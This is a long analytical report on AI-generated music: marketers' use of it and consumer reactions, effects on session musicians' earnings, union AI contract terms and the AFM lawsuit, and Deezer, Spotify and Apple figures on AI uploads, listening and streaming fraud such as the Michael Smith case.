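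Companies that sell human-made music give several reasons to keep commissioning it. PCAM's *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform* cites the weak copyright protection for Suno's output. Antfood's *In a World of Cheap Music, What’s Valuable?* concedes that AI music is often impressive, but argues that brands benefit when people hear the same musical idea across campaigns. Antfood, which makes music for adverts, says this is as true of a $600 stock track as of a Rolling Stones song. But a brand could also use the same AI-generated tune for ten years.

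Stephen Arnold Music's *Good Commercial Music Targets Emotions* quotes Nancy Walecki, a writer for The Atlantic, who tried generating jingles and couldn't remember any of them afterwards. This is one person's experience, and most human jingles are forgettable too. Iversen cites a 1990 study in which people remembered products best when the advert had specially composed music and worst when it used the original version of a hit song. That supports using jingles over hit songs, but it doesn't favour human jingles over generated ones, which are also specially made. A fair test would play people both human and generated jingles and ask them a week later which brands they remembered.

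### What marketers say they use

Adobe, which sells AI tools for making adverts, surveyed 205 marketers in the United States for *Consumer perceptions of AI-generated music in advertising*. Eight percent used AI-generated music and another 16 percent used both AI music and AI voices, for a total of 24 percent, or about 49 people. A further 33 percent were considering AI audio of some kind. Even if the sample were random, the true share using AI music could be anywhere from about 18 to 30 percent.

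The survey does not separate drafts from finished adverts. A marketer who generated a temporary track and then hired a composer would be in the same 24 percent as one who broadcast a generated jingle. Adobe also refers to AI audio in "ads, videos, and customer experiences", so some of the 24 percent may have used it only in a training film. The figure could also be too low, since D'Addario's marketers would have said no.

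Almost half of the marketers named faster production as a benefit, and 41 percent named lower costs. An agency can work faster by generating demos and still pay for the final music, but savings on talent or studio time reduce what performers or studios earn.

A larger poll is even less informative about music. EMARKETER's *Marketers double down on creative automation spending as buyers demand authenticity* describes a Harris poll of 1,415 marketers and 3,547 consumers in seven countries, conducted for Canva, another company that sells AI design tools. It found that 99 percent of marketing leaders planned to spend more on AI tools in 2026, but the increase could go entirely to other tools, such as image generators.

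Neither poll shows what share of finished adverts contain generated music. Researchers could find out by asking agencies where the final music in their last ten adverts came from, what it cost, and what they would have used if generators did not exist. The last answer would be partly guesswork, but it would at least separate lost commissions from replaced stock tracks and from adverts that would otherwise have had no music.

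### Does disclosure cost the buyer anything?

In Adobe's survey of 850 American consumers, 56 percent said they would be less likely to buy from a brand that used AI audio in its adverts. Adobe puts more emphasis on the other 44 percent, which combines people who would be more likely to buy with people who wouldn't care.

The 56 percent figure is a poor forecast of lost sales. It covers AI voices as well as music, and people often say they will avoid a product and then buy it. ContentGrip's *AI-generated music in ads* reports that only 11 percent of respondents to the same survey thought AI music could reduce their interest in a brand. Consumers were also more comfortable with it in adverts for technology (34 percent) than for luxury brands (16 percent). Canva's poll shows how much the wording matters, since 70 percent of consumers said AI adverts were "missing their soul" and 68 percent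 said they didn't mind AI adverts that were relevant or helpful.

Experiments are more informative, because they let people hear the music. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, report three studies with German-speaking participants:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018 and 2021) | 2,000 | Asked about attitudes to AI music | Most people were not against it |
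| 2 (2024) | 425 | Played electronic dance music with or without an AI label | The label did not lower ratings |
| 3 (2024) | 1,248 | Played human and AI songs, pop and dance, with or without disclosing their origin | People slightly preferred AI songs until they learned their origin |

The third study also measured how much people would pay to listen to a song. When people were not told which songs were AI-generated, they valued AI and human songs equally. Telling them lowered both the amount they would pay for AI songs and their interest in hearing them again. Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute this effect mainly to pop listeners, which fits the lack of any penalty for dance music in the second study.

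Other researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes found people engaged less with music labeled as AI, even when a human had composed it. But PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes a study from Singapore in which the label did not bias listeners against pop songs.

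Surveys suggest that any penalty may have grown since 2024. The data company Luminate asked Americans whether they would be more or less interested in music if they knew it was AI-generated. Schomer reports that the "less interested" outnumbered the "more interested" by 13 percentage points in May 2025 and by 20 points that November. Among the youngest listeners, aged 13 and over, the gap grew from 6 to 16 points. Each survey had around 1,700 respondents, all of whom had heard of generative AI.

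Music listeners objected less to AI when it supplied only part of the music. In November, 29 percent were comfortable with AI-generated instrumentals in a song, 30 percent were indifferent and 42 percent were uncomfortable. For a whole song composed by AI, 24 percent were comfortable and 46 percent were uncomfortable. But net comfort with AI instrumentals (the share comfortable minus the share uncomfortable) had fallen 9 points since May.

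### Why adverts may be different

People choose which songs to hear, and often care about the singer, but they rarely choose to hear an advert. They hear its music for 15 or 30 seconds, usually under a voice, and pay nothing for it, so a fall in the price someone would pay to hear a song again has no direct equivalent in advertising. Advertisers care whether people notice the advert, remember the brand and buy the product. Labelling the music as AI-generated could lower someone's opinion of it without changing any of those outcomes.

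The second German study and Luminate's figures on instrumentals suggest a small penalty or none for a plain instrumental under a voiceover. A sung jingle is closer to a pop song, where the German research found the largest effect. It is also the part of the advert that people are supposed to enjoy and repeat, so they may mind more if they learn that it was AI-generated.

A label could also do more harm in an advert than on a song. Someone who dislikes AI music can skip a song, but annoyance at the music in an advert carries over to the product. Among Adobe's consumers, 13 percent assumed that brands used AI music to cut costs, an impression a luxury brand would want to avoid. D'Addario sells strings to guitarists, who have better reasons than most customers to object to generated guitar music. It also made matters worse with false denials and deleted comments, so its experience doesn't show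 how much harm an honest label would do.

None of these studies labelled the music in a real advert and measured sales. An advertiser could do so fairly cheaply by repeating Iversen's test with the same generated track in both clips and a short notice in one of them. The test would need far more than 206 clicks, and customers who had not volunteered for a music study.

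## Session musicians and working composers: earnings, surveys and contracts

Session singers seldom find out when they lose a booking to a music generator, because the producer doesn't call them. Researchers can instead look for the effect in national pay statistics. The strongest such study found no measurable fall in American artists' earnings up to 2024, but it is much less informative about session players and library composers than about artists in general.

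### American artists' pay up to 2024

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025; published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) compares artistic occupations that AI could affect a lot with others that it could affect only a little. It also uses surveys from the polling company Gallup. Christos Makridis works at Gallup and at Arizona State University.

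The comparison depends on an index of exposure to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The index estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that such a model could plausibly do or help with. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives these scores:

| Occupation | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
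| Disc jockeys, art directors, producers and directors | About 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

Makridis used a form of difference-in-differences that treats exposure as a matter of degree. In simplified form, the calculation for each year is:

change in earnings = change common to all artists + b × exposure

If b were −10 percent, composers would have lost 7 percent and dancers 0.4 percent because of their exposure. The estimates of b for the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 help show whether the occupations were already diverging.

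The estimated changes in earnings after the release were slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In an interview for W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis said "the standard errors were high". An estimated gain of 2 percent with a standard error of 4 percentage points, for example, would be compatible with anything from a 6 percent loss to a 10 percent gain. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a collapse in pay than against a moderate fall.

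Employment may have suffered more than pay. In 2023 it grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to generative AI, though only in some versions of the analysis. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI* (2026), Makridis points out that hiring can change before pay does. But the Hollywood strikes also cost animators, directors and composers work that year, so AI may not be the cause of the slower growth.

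### Freelancers and other gaps in the data

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage statistics, one of the study's two main sources, cover only workers on payrolls and so omit self-employed musicians. The bureau's *Musicians and singers* reports about 169,800 jobs in 2024, of which self-employed people held 47 percent, or some 80,000.

Makridis also found no fall in earnings in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes the self-employed. Earnings in the more exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023, then lost some of that gain in 2024. However, the survey classifies people by their main job. A school music teacher who sings on jingles at weekends counts as a teacher, so any loss of singing income would not appear as a fall in musicians' earnings.

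Hours worked rose more clearly than earnings, which could mean that artists earned less per hour. Makridis suggests that AI may have led artists to experiment and revise more. But hours began rising in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month, so at least part of the increase must have another cause, perhaps the recovery from the pandemic.

A more serious problem with applying the index to musicians is that it measures what language models can do, which doesn't include singing. A session singer's work should therefore score low, even though Suno can replace it. If music generators reduced singers' income while the index counted singers among the less exposed artists, comparing more and less exposed artists would understate the damage.

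The occupational groups are also so broad that library composers could suffer large losses without much effect on the group figures. "Music directors and composers" includes conductors and church choir directors, whose pay doesn't depend on the market for background music.

The data end in 2024, the year Suno released the first model it said could make "radio-quality" music. The bureau also builds each year's payroll figures from three years of surveys, so the 2024 figures include some answers from before ChatGPT existed. Makridis acknowledges that the study covers only the early days of the technology.

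Freelance websites, where many singers and players sell parts they record at home, could show a change sooner. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes several studies of Upwork and similar sites. They found that AI tended to replace language-heavy work and to help technical workers. One study sorted job posts into categories such as writing, software development, engineering and graphic design. A fall in demand for writing is weak evidence about demand for backing vocals.

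### Surveys: lost work and the fear of it

Surveys can reach musicians whom the pay statistics miss, but the results depend heavily on the question. Goldmedia's figure of 71 percent comes from a question of the type "Are you worried that AI will take your work?", which calls for a forecast. Musicians asked whether they have already lost work to AI often have to guess, since they rarely know why a client stopped calling. It would be better to ask about a particular client who used to hire the musician and now uses a generator.

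Even with well-worded questions, a survey can overstate how many musicians have lost work to AI if those who have are more likely to respond. Suppose a union has 30,000 members and 3,000 of them, or 10 percent, have lost work to AI. If 15 percent of those 3,000 answer a survey but only 5 percent of the other 27,000 do, the union gets 450 replies from members who have lost work and 1,350 from members who haven't. It would then find that 25 percent of respondents had lost work, two and a half times the true share.

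The union could address this by picking a few hundred members at random and pursuing them until most had answered. Sending the same survey to more members would not fix it, because the same kinds of people would reply. The survey also never reaches musicians who have already given up and left the union, which skews the results in the other direction.

### Musicians who use AI to work faster

Many musicians use AI themselves. Sonarworks, which makes software for correcting the sound of speakers and headphones, commissioned a survey from the magazine Sound on Sound, and almost 1,200 music creators responded. *AI & Music Tech In 2026* (Inglis, 2026) reports that about one in five used AI regularly, around half used it occasionally or experimentally, and fewer than 20 percent had no interest in it.

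Almost three-fifths of respondents thought AI could speed up or automate tedious jobs such as tuning vocals, editing drums and managing files. This figure reflects opinion and does not measure time saved. More than a quarter said the AI tools they had tried were not good enough for professional work.

Inglis considers the results representative because over 70 percent of respondents were working professionals with more than a decade's experience. But their experience doesn't show that they thought like the professionals who didn't answer the survey. Sonarworks also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells an AI vocalist.

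Most of the benefits in the survey go to producers, who often hire session musicians. Just under a third saw AI as a way to save money, and some of those savings could come out of singers' fees.

Two-thirds of respondents named electronic dance music and mainstream pop as kinds of music that AI could generate more easily, and half named ambient and functional music, which includes much of what stock libraries sell. They thought film and game scores were less vulnerable, and jazz, blues and classical music the least vulnerable. While 58 percent expected AI to have mainly a supporting role, 9 percent expected full automation.

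Gallup's surveys of American workers suggest that artists mostly use AI early in their work. About one in four artists used it frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and artists were especially likely to use it to generate ideas. Using a chatbot to think of titles takes no work from anyone, but a composer who sketches a song with a generated vocal may no longer need a demo singer.

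### Which session tasks are exposed

Demo vocals are probably the session work most exposed to generative AI. A songwriter hires a singer to make a demo so that an artist or client can judge the song, and the public usually doesn't hear the recording. Weak copyright protection and a slightly artificial voice therefore matter less than they would on a record. The singer can lose more than the demo fee, because a demo vocal sometimes ends up in the finished advert, as the British singer's £250 demo did.

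Backing vocals are vulnerable to replacement by AI because listeners concentrate on the lead singer. Producers could already thicken a chorus by recording the same singer several times, but a generator can supply several voices that sound like different people, with words and harmonies, and the producer doesn't have to write out the parts.

Replacing string and horn players with AI saves the most per booking. At the American union rate for records, a three-hour session with eight string players, including a leader on double pay, costs about $4,395, or roughly $5,000 with pension contributions. A monthly Suno subscription costs far less, but many producers had stopped paying that much for strings long before Suno existed.

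Sampled instruments are collections of recorded notes that a composer plays from a keyboard or enters on a computer. Someone still has to choose every note and make the phrasing believable, whereas an AI music generator produces both the notes and the performance. Sampled instruments had already taken over much of the low-budget orchestral work, but they were poor at singing new lyrics, so generators bring more new competition for singers than for violinists.

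This also affects how to count losses. If a television composer replaces sampled strings with generated ones, no string player loses a booking, because the composer wasn't going to hire one, but the company that sells the samples may lose a customer.

Replacement takes are short recordings that correct or change an existing performance. Pitch-correction software has long let producers fix a bad note without calling the singer back. With a clone of the singer's voice, a producer can also change a word, for example when an advertiser renames a product. Software can also replace an instrumentalist's part, as when somebody used Suno Studio to "regenerate" the guitar track in D'Addario's video.

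### What the union contracts provide

Two American unions have negotiated AI terms for recorded music. SAG-AFTRA, which represents singers as well as actors, has an *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* as part of its contract with record labels. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents instrumentalists, has AI terms for film scores in its *Basic Theatrical Motion Picture Agreement of 2024*. The AFM is also in court over what its older contract with record labels, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, requires.

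| Contract | AI use that requires payment | Is the performer's consent required? |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA, records | Releasing a clone of a singer's voice, and some tracks with synthetic voices | Yes, for a clone |
| AFM, films | Generating new music from players' recordings | No |
| AFM, records | Disputed in court | AFM is demanding it |

None of the AI terms in the film agreement or the singers' agreement requires an employer to hire a person. Separately, the film agreement requires producers who use its low-budget terms to employ a minimum number of musicians, according to AFM's *Theatrical Motion Pictures*.

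### Singers on records

A label needs a singer's written consent before it releases a recording that features a digital replica of that singer's voice. The consent must describe the intended use, and it normally covers a single project, such as an album. A session singer gets at least the pay for three "sides", each roughly one song. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) adds that a label must give the singer 48 hours' notice of a session to create a replica and must pay for the singer's time.

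The definition of a replica favours well-known singers because the clone must be "readily identifiable as and attributed to that individual artist". Few listeners could identify a backing singer by ear, so a label could argue that a clone of that singer's voice is not a replica. The definition also excludes imitations by other singers and a voice blended from several people's voices.

If a dispute arises over consent, the singer can ask the label to stop distributing the track. A label that promptly makes a good-faith effort to do so owes nothing further.

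The agreement also covers invented voices that sound human but don't sound like any particular person. When a label uses one in place of a singer it would have hired, it must pay streaming royalties into a union fund as though a person had sung, but that singer gets no session fee.

This rule applies only if US copyright law protects the recording. A recording with human players and a synthetic singer should normally qualify, but a fully AI-generated one might not, because American courts require a human author. A label could therefore owe less if it replaced all the performers than if it replaced only the singer.

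The labels must also report when they license such tracks for other media and, if the union asks, bargain with it over payment. Those duties expire with the contract on 31 December 2026.

### Players on film scores

The film agreement entitles musicians to payment when a producer feeds their recordings into a generator to create substantially different music for a film. It covers recordings made since 7 July 2024. For every 15 minutes of generated music in the finished film, each player on the original recording gets three hours' pay at the rate for recording multiple parts.

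A soloist whose recording is used to generate another solo gets two session fees. In the agreement's example, a producer uses a violin recording to generate a trumpet part. The violinist is paid, but the trumpeter the producer might have hired gets nothing. If the violin recording came from a different film, the violinist gets a third session fee.

Under these terms, a producer who types a description into Suno without uploading any of the musicians' recordings owes them nothing. Generating a part from text is therefore cheaper than generating it from recordings of the film's own musicians. The agreement also excludes synthesizers, sampled instruments and software that makes one violin sound like several, all of which producers used before AI generators.

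The players can't refuse, and the producer doesn't have to tell the union until 30 days after the film is first shown. The only remedy for a violation is money. Each payment also earns the producer a three-hour credit towards the minimum scoring hours in the union's television agreement, so paying for generated music can reduce the hours that a television producer must give to human players.

### The dispute over AI training

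The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026 over recordings they had licensed to AI companies. AFM's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* alleges that Universal licensed recordings to Udio, and Warner to both Udio and Suno, without paying the session musicians or telling the union which recordings were involved. The union has since replaced Warner's parent company as a defendant with two of its labels, Warner Records and Atlantic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

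The case depends on a "new use" clause. When a label uses a recording for a purpose the contract doesn't cover, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned by recording it for that purpose. If a pop record goes into a film, for example, the musicians can receive film rates.

The labels reply that the clause can't set a price for AI training because no union contract covers sessions held for that purpose (Complete Music Update, 2026). AFM answers that the labels must pay for any new use, even if no rate exists yet. In September, the judge was considering the labels' request to dismiss the case (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*).

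The labels' argument about the price is partly persuasive, but the clause also requires them to tell the union which recordings they license for new uses, regardless of any rate. The contract already gives musicians a percentage of the licence revenue for some new uses, such as video games. A similar percentage for AI would avoid the need to imagine a training session.

The union is also trying to settle the question by negotiation. The contract expired in January 2026, and the two sides extended it to the end of July, according to AFM's *SRLA Signatory Packet rates through 7.31.2026* (2026). Elsila (2026) calls AI "the real battleground" in the talks that began in March. In *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), AFM demands consent, credit and compensation whenever AI companies use musicians' work, and says talks are due to resume on 3 November.

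A victory in court would pay musicians for recordings they have already made, but it would not bring back bookings lost to AI generators. Most of the money would go to people who played on major-label records, not to newcomers who have yet to get a session.

### Who is left out

The AFM label contract covers instrumentalists, leaders, arrangers, orchestrators and copyists, but does not list composers. It binds only employers who have agreed to it, and only for work in the United States and Canada. British session players have a separate agreement with the labels.

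Much of the work most exposed to generators therefore falls outside these contracts. A library composer who sells a track in a buyout and a guitarist who records parts at home for a producer who has signed no union agreement are protected only by the terms of their own deals. If the guitarist gave up all rights for a single fee, the producer may be able to feed the recording into a generator instead of hiring the guitarist again.

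## Deezer's counts: many AI uploads, few listeners, much fraud

How much musicians lose from the streaming royalty pool depends on how often people play AI tracks, not on how many exist. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has published figures on both since it began scanning new music for AI in January 2025.

### Uploads

At the start, Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. The table draws on Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), Deezer's November statement (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

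| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | About 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

The newest figure, from October 2026, is again nearly 90,000 a day, given in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* by Deezer's press contact (Wendel, 2026). The wording is almost the same as in July, so either growth had stopped or the company had not updated the number. If growth did stop, Suno's download limits, which began on 3 September, may have contributed.

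The number of other tracks hardly changed between November and June. Deezer's figures don't show musicians pulling back as human sellers did on the stock image website that Goldberg and Lam studied. This makes sense, because releasing a song costs little and many people do it without expecting to earn anything. However, the "other" tracks include any AI music that Deezer missed, so human uploads could have fallen a little without the figures showing it.

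Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says AI-assisted music is harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). The count therefore excludes much of the AI use that takes work away from session musicians.

The count also depends on Deezer's own detector, which looks for traces that particular generators leave in the audio. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) found that the detector missed the songs they had made with two free generators, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step. They then built a detector for those two and ran it on 10,000 Deezer songs without an AI label. It flagged 0.4 percent, so these generators add little to the total. Tracks altered to escape detection could add more.

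Deezer's totals do not fit its daily figures very well. It detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves more than 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day. The highest daily average Deezer has reported is 90,000. Deezer doesn't explain the difference, but it may have found older AI tracks by scanning its existing catalogue or improving its detector.

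### Listening

AI tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, a range the company gave in April, July and October 2026. Their share could have doubled over those months and still fallen within that range.

Deezer judged up to 85 percent of these streams fraudulent in 2025, meaning that they were fake plays intended to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, the figure was 8 percent. If AI tracks had 2 percent of all streams, their fraudulent plays made up 1.7 percent of all streams, or about a fifth of the fraud on Deezer. If they had 1 or 3 percent, their share of the fraud would be about a tenth or a third. Most streaming fraud on Deezer therefore still uses tracks that its detector classifies as human-made.

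Deezer also concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 85 percent describes streams, not uploads. A few thousand tracks could attract nearly all the fake plays while millions of others, uploaded by amateurs, got none. Deezer also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it has been selling its detector to other companies since January 2026 as a way to reduce fraud.

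AI tracks also get few listeners on Deezer partly because the company keeps the ones it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners mostly have to search for them or follow a link. Spotify has no such rule. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) describes how Spotify recommended two albums by an AI band in users' weekly discovery playlists in the summer of 2025.

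Many people have AI tracks in their playlists without realising it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one. In the accompanying survey of eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. But even a very small share of AI music can produce the 57 percent figure. If 0.3 percent of saved tracks are AI-generated and are distributed randomly among listeners, 57 percent of people with 280 saved tracks will have at least one.

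### Apple Music, Spotify and other counts

Other services have published less than Deezer, and their figures measure different things:

| Service or study | AI share of new music | AI share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Over 50% of deliveries on peak days, June 2026 | 1–3% of streams, including fraud |
| Apple Music | More than a third of deliveries, April 2026 | Below 0.5% |
| Spotify, estimated by Wu and colleagues | Over 40% of releases in a week of November 2025 | About 0.3% of royalties, January–May 2026 |
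| SubmitHub | 23.2% of releases analysed, July 2026 | Not measured |

Apple's figures come from an interview with Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* quotes him as saying that Apple has built its own detector, which also identifies the AI generator used. A month later, Apple told labels that AI music made up "significantly less than 1%" of plays, 9to5Mac reports.

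Fraud could explain most of why AI music's share of streams appears several times higher on Deezer than on Apple Music. Excluding the 85 percent of AI streams counted as fraud leaves between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all Deezer streams. Apple hasn't said whether its figure includes fake plays.

The Spotify estimate is the most detailed. Wu and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, used a list of Spotify's tracks released by the activist group Anna's Archive. They searched Deezer for the 53 million tracks that had come out since the start of 2024, found 40.7 million, and copied Deezer's AI labels. In January 2024, less than 1 percent of each week's new tracks were AI-generated. In the last full week of data, in November 2025, the new tracks included 202,046 AI-generated ones, 238,646 human-made ones and 60,022 that the researchers could not classify.

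That is about 40 percent AI, compared with the 34 percent Deezer reported the same month. Deezer labels whole albums as AI, so the researchers counted every track on a labelled album as AI. This would inflate the figure if many albums mixed human and AI tracks, though the AI acts they checked did not mix the two. Both figures depend on Deezer's detector, so their agreement does not independently confirm its accuracy.

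Wu and colleagues estimated that AI tracks earned $13.4 million, or about 0.3 percent, of the royalties Spotify paid for plays in the first five months of 2026. This estimate is probably somewhat too low for AI music as a whole, because they followed a fixed set of tracks that seems to leave out most releases from 2026.

Most tracks on Spotify got few plays, and AI tracks were more likely to. Over the five months, 93 percent of AI tracks got fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 68 percent of human-made tracks. The difference was proportionally larger among successful tracks. One in 100 human-made tracks reached 100,000 plays, compared with one in 1,000 AI tracks.

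SubmitHub, a website where musicians send their songs to playlists and blogs, has the lowest estimate of the AI share of uploads. Mixmag Asia reports that SubmitHub ran its own detector on more than a million releases from July 2026 and found that 23.2 percent were fully AI-generated and another 15.3 percent contained generated audio that somebody had modified. Deezer was receiving roughly 180,000 tracks a day by then, or over five million a month, so SubmitHub analysed only a fraction of new music. Its sample may have contained fewer of the mass uploads.

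SubmitHub's detector may also be wrong about some artists. When SubmitHub asked the artists it had flagged in 2026, 31 percent denied using AI, according to MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI*. If every denial were true and these artists were typical, the combined share for July would fall from 38.5 to about 27 percent. But artists have reasons to lie, and some may not know that a producer used AI on their song.

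There are fewer figures for China, where Tencent Music runs the world's second-largest streaming business. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a report by the trade publication Music Ally that 56.9 percent of new independent songs there are AI-generated. This figure leaves out songs from record labels, so it is probably higher than the share of all new songs on a service. Tidal, a smaller service, does not seem to have published a count.

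Spotify's best-known figure is the 75 million AI-generated tracks that TechSpot reports it removed in 2025. Wu and colleagues quote Spotify calling the tracks "spammy", but spam includes duplicates and other tricks that need no AI. We don't know how many tracks people uploaded or how often anyone played them, so we can't express the 75 million as a share of uploads or plays.

### Why people upload thousands of tracks

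A small group of uploaders releases most AI tracks. Wu and colleagues found that only 2.7 percent of the AI acts on Spotify released 30 or more AI tracks a month. By October 2025 these acts, which numbered fewer than 10,000, were releasing more AI music than all the others combined. One act had uploaded over 60,000 tracks. One person can run many acts, so the number of people may be even smaller.

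Mass uploading can pay without fraud because it costs so little. The researchers calculated that a person could generate 6,000 songs in a year with a $100 subscription and distribute them all for another $26, or about two cents a song in total. A track with 6,000 plays a month earns roughly $200 a year, so one such track would cover the whole cost.

Most mass uploaders are not this successful. In the latest month of data, 254 of them released 1,772 tracks that reached this level, while 2,196 other AI acts released 6,703 such tracks. The researchers suspect that some of the most profitable mass uploaders rely on fake plays, but could not check this.

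Under Suno's new limits, 6,000 songs would cost $2,400 at 40 cents a download, and the uploader would need 12 successes instead of one. Uploaders can still avoid the limits by using Suno Studio, or a free generator and a decent graphics card.

### The Michael Smith case

The prosecution of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, shows how streaming fraud works. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith in September 2024 with collecting more than $10 million in royalties through fake plays of AI songs. He pleaded guilty in 2026, according to a Justice Department notice that the law firm Venable (2026) cites.

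Smith created thousands of accounts on streaming services and used software to play his own songs on them around the clock. The indictment quotes his calculations from October 2017. He had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, and he expected an average of half a cent per play:

1,040 × 636 × $0.005 = $3,307 a day

That is about $1.2 million a year. The services paid it from the same pool as everyone else's royalties, so musicians whose songs people were really playing earned less.

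The scheme needed a huge number of songs to avoid attracting attention. Smith's accounts could make 661,440 plays a day. Spread over 100 songs, that would have been more than 6,600 daily plays each, enough to make an unknown act stand out. With 100,000 songs, each would get fewer than seven plays a day. Smith could not write that many songs, so he got them from the head of an AI music company.

He was doing this years before Suno existed. Suno and its rivals have since made a similar supply of songs available to anyone, but a fraudster still has to create the accounts, pay for them and disguise their locations.

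Spotify has made it harder to spread plays so thinly. It announced in late 2023 that tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams would no longer earn royalties, a change that *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) discusses. In the example above, each of the 100,000 songs gets about 2,400 plays a year. Split evenly across the four services Smith used, that is about 600 plays on each, so Spotify would now pay nothing. A fraudster can respond by using fewer songs, but each song then becomes easier to spot. The rule also takes royalties away from human musicians with small audiences.

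Fraud remains common on other services. Apple cancelled royalties for about 2 billion manipulated plays in 2025 and returned the money to the pool, according to ETtoday's *AI音樂量暴增但收聽不到0.5% Apple Music年底前強制標註AI生成內容* (2026). At Smith's rate of half a cent per play, those plays would have been worth about $10 million. Apple did not report how many of them were of AI songs.

### What AI tracks take from the royalty pool

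Most large streaming services divide royalties by share of streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). In February 2026, several artists' rights groups claimed in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI music was diluting the royalty pool.

Suppose a service has a pool of €100 million and AI tracks draw 2 percent of streams, the middle of Deezer's range. With no filter for fraud, they would take €2 million. If the service finds that 85 percent of those streams are fraudulent and removes them, the AI tracks keep 0.3 streams out of every 98.3 that remain:

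(2 × 0.15) ÷ (100 − 2 × 0.85) = 0.31 percent

They would therefore take about €0.3 million. A musician who would have earned €1,000 if the service had no AI tracks would lose €20 without a filter and €3 with one.

| AI share of streams | No filter | All AI fraud removed | Half of AI fraud removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €1 million | €0.15 million | €0.58 million |
| 2% | €2 million | €0.31 million | €1.16 million |
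| 3% | €3 million | €0.46 million | €1.75 million |

The last column matters because Deezer can only report the fraud it finds. If it found only half, the real loss would be almost four times the filtered figure. How much money musicians lose to AI tracks therefore depends heavily on how well a service detects fake plays, whether or not it can identify AI-generated songs.

The calculation is simplified in other ways. Deezer does not pay artists by plain pro rata, and it would also remove fraudulent streams of human-made tracks, which raises the AI share slightly, to 0.33 percent. The "no filter" column assumes that people's listening stays the same. If a service recommended AI tracks as freely as any others, people would probably play them more, and a fraud filter would not remove those genuine plays.

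Even so, the Spotify estimate of 0.3 percent is close to the filtered figure, although Spotify doesn't exclude AI tracks from its recommendations. It can also be compared with PMP Strategy's forecast that AI music would take about 5 percent of streaming revenue in 2025. In early 2026, AI music's share on Spotify was about a sixteenth of that. Even if Wu and colleagues missed two thirds of the AI music, its share would still be below 1 percent. PMP Strategy's figure for 2025 was far too high, though its forecast for 2028 may still prove correct.

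Most AI tracks that earn money earn very little. About 7 percent of the AI tracks in the Spotify study had enough plays to qualify for royalties, and three quarters of those earned less than $10 each over five months. Only 1,632 tracks earned more than $1,000.

### Sleep, study and mood music

Even with an average loss of 0.3 percent, a few musicians could lose a lot. Those who make music for sleeping, studying and relaxing are probably the most exposed, because their listeners often choose a playlist for its mood and never look at the artists' names. These listeners also play many tracks. Someone who leaves four-minute tracks on during eight hours of sleep plays 120 of them, and each play is worth as much to the artist as one by a devoted fan.

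Cheap anonymous tracks took over much of this market before AI generators were good enough to do so. In a January 2025 investigation for *Harper's Magazine*, the journalist Liz Pelly described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied background music, often under invented artist names, on terms that cost Spotify less than ordinary royalties, and Spotify's staff put it on popular mood playlists. Pelly found that such tracks made up nearly all of more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus", "Ambient Relaxation" and "Deep Sleep". Spotify denied that it had encouraged its editors to add them.

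Real musicians made these recordings. Some told Pelly they recorded batches of deliberately simple pieces for an upfront fee, much as composers do for a stock music library. One supplier was Epidemic Sound, which can earn money from the same quiet piano piece in a customer's video and on a playlist.

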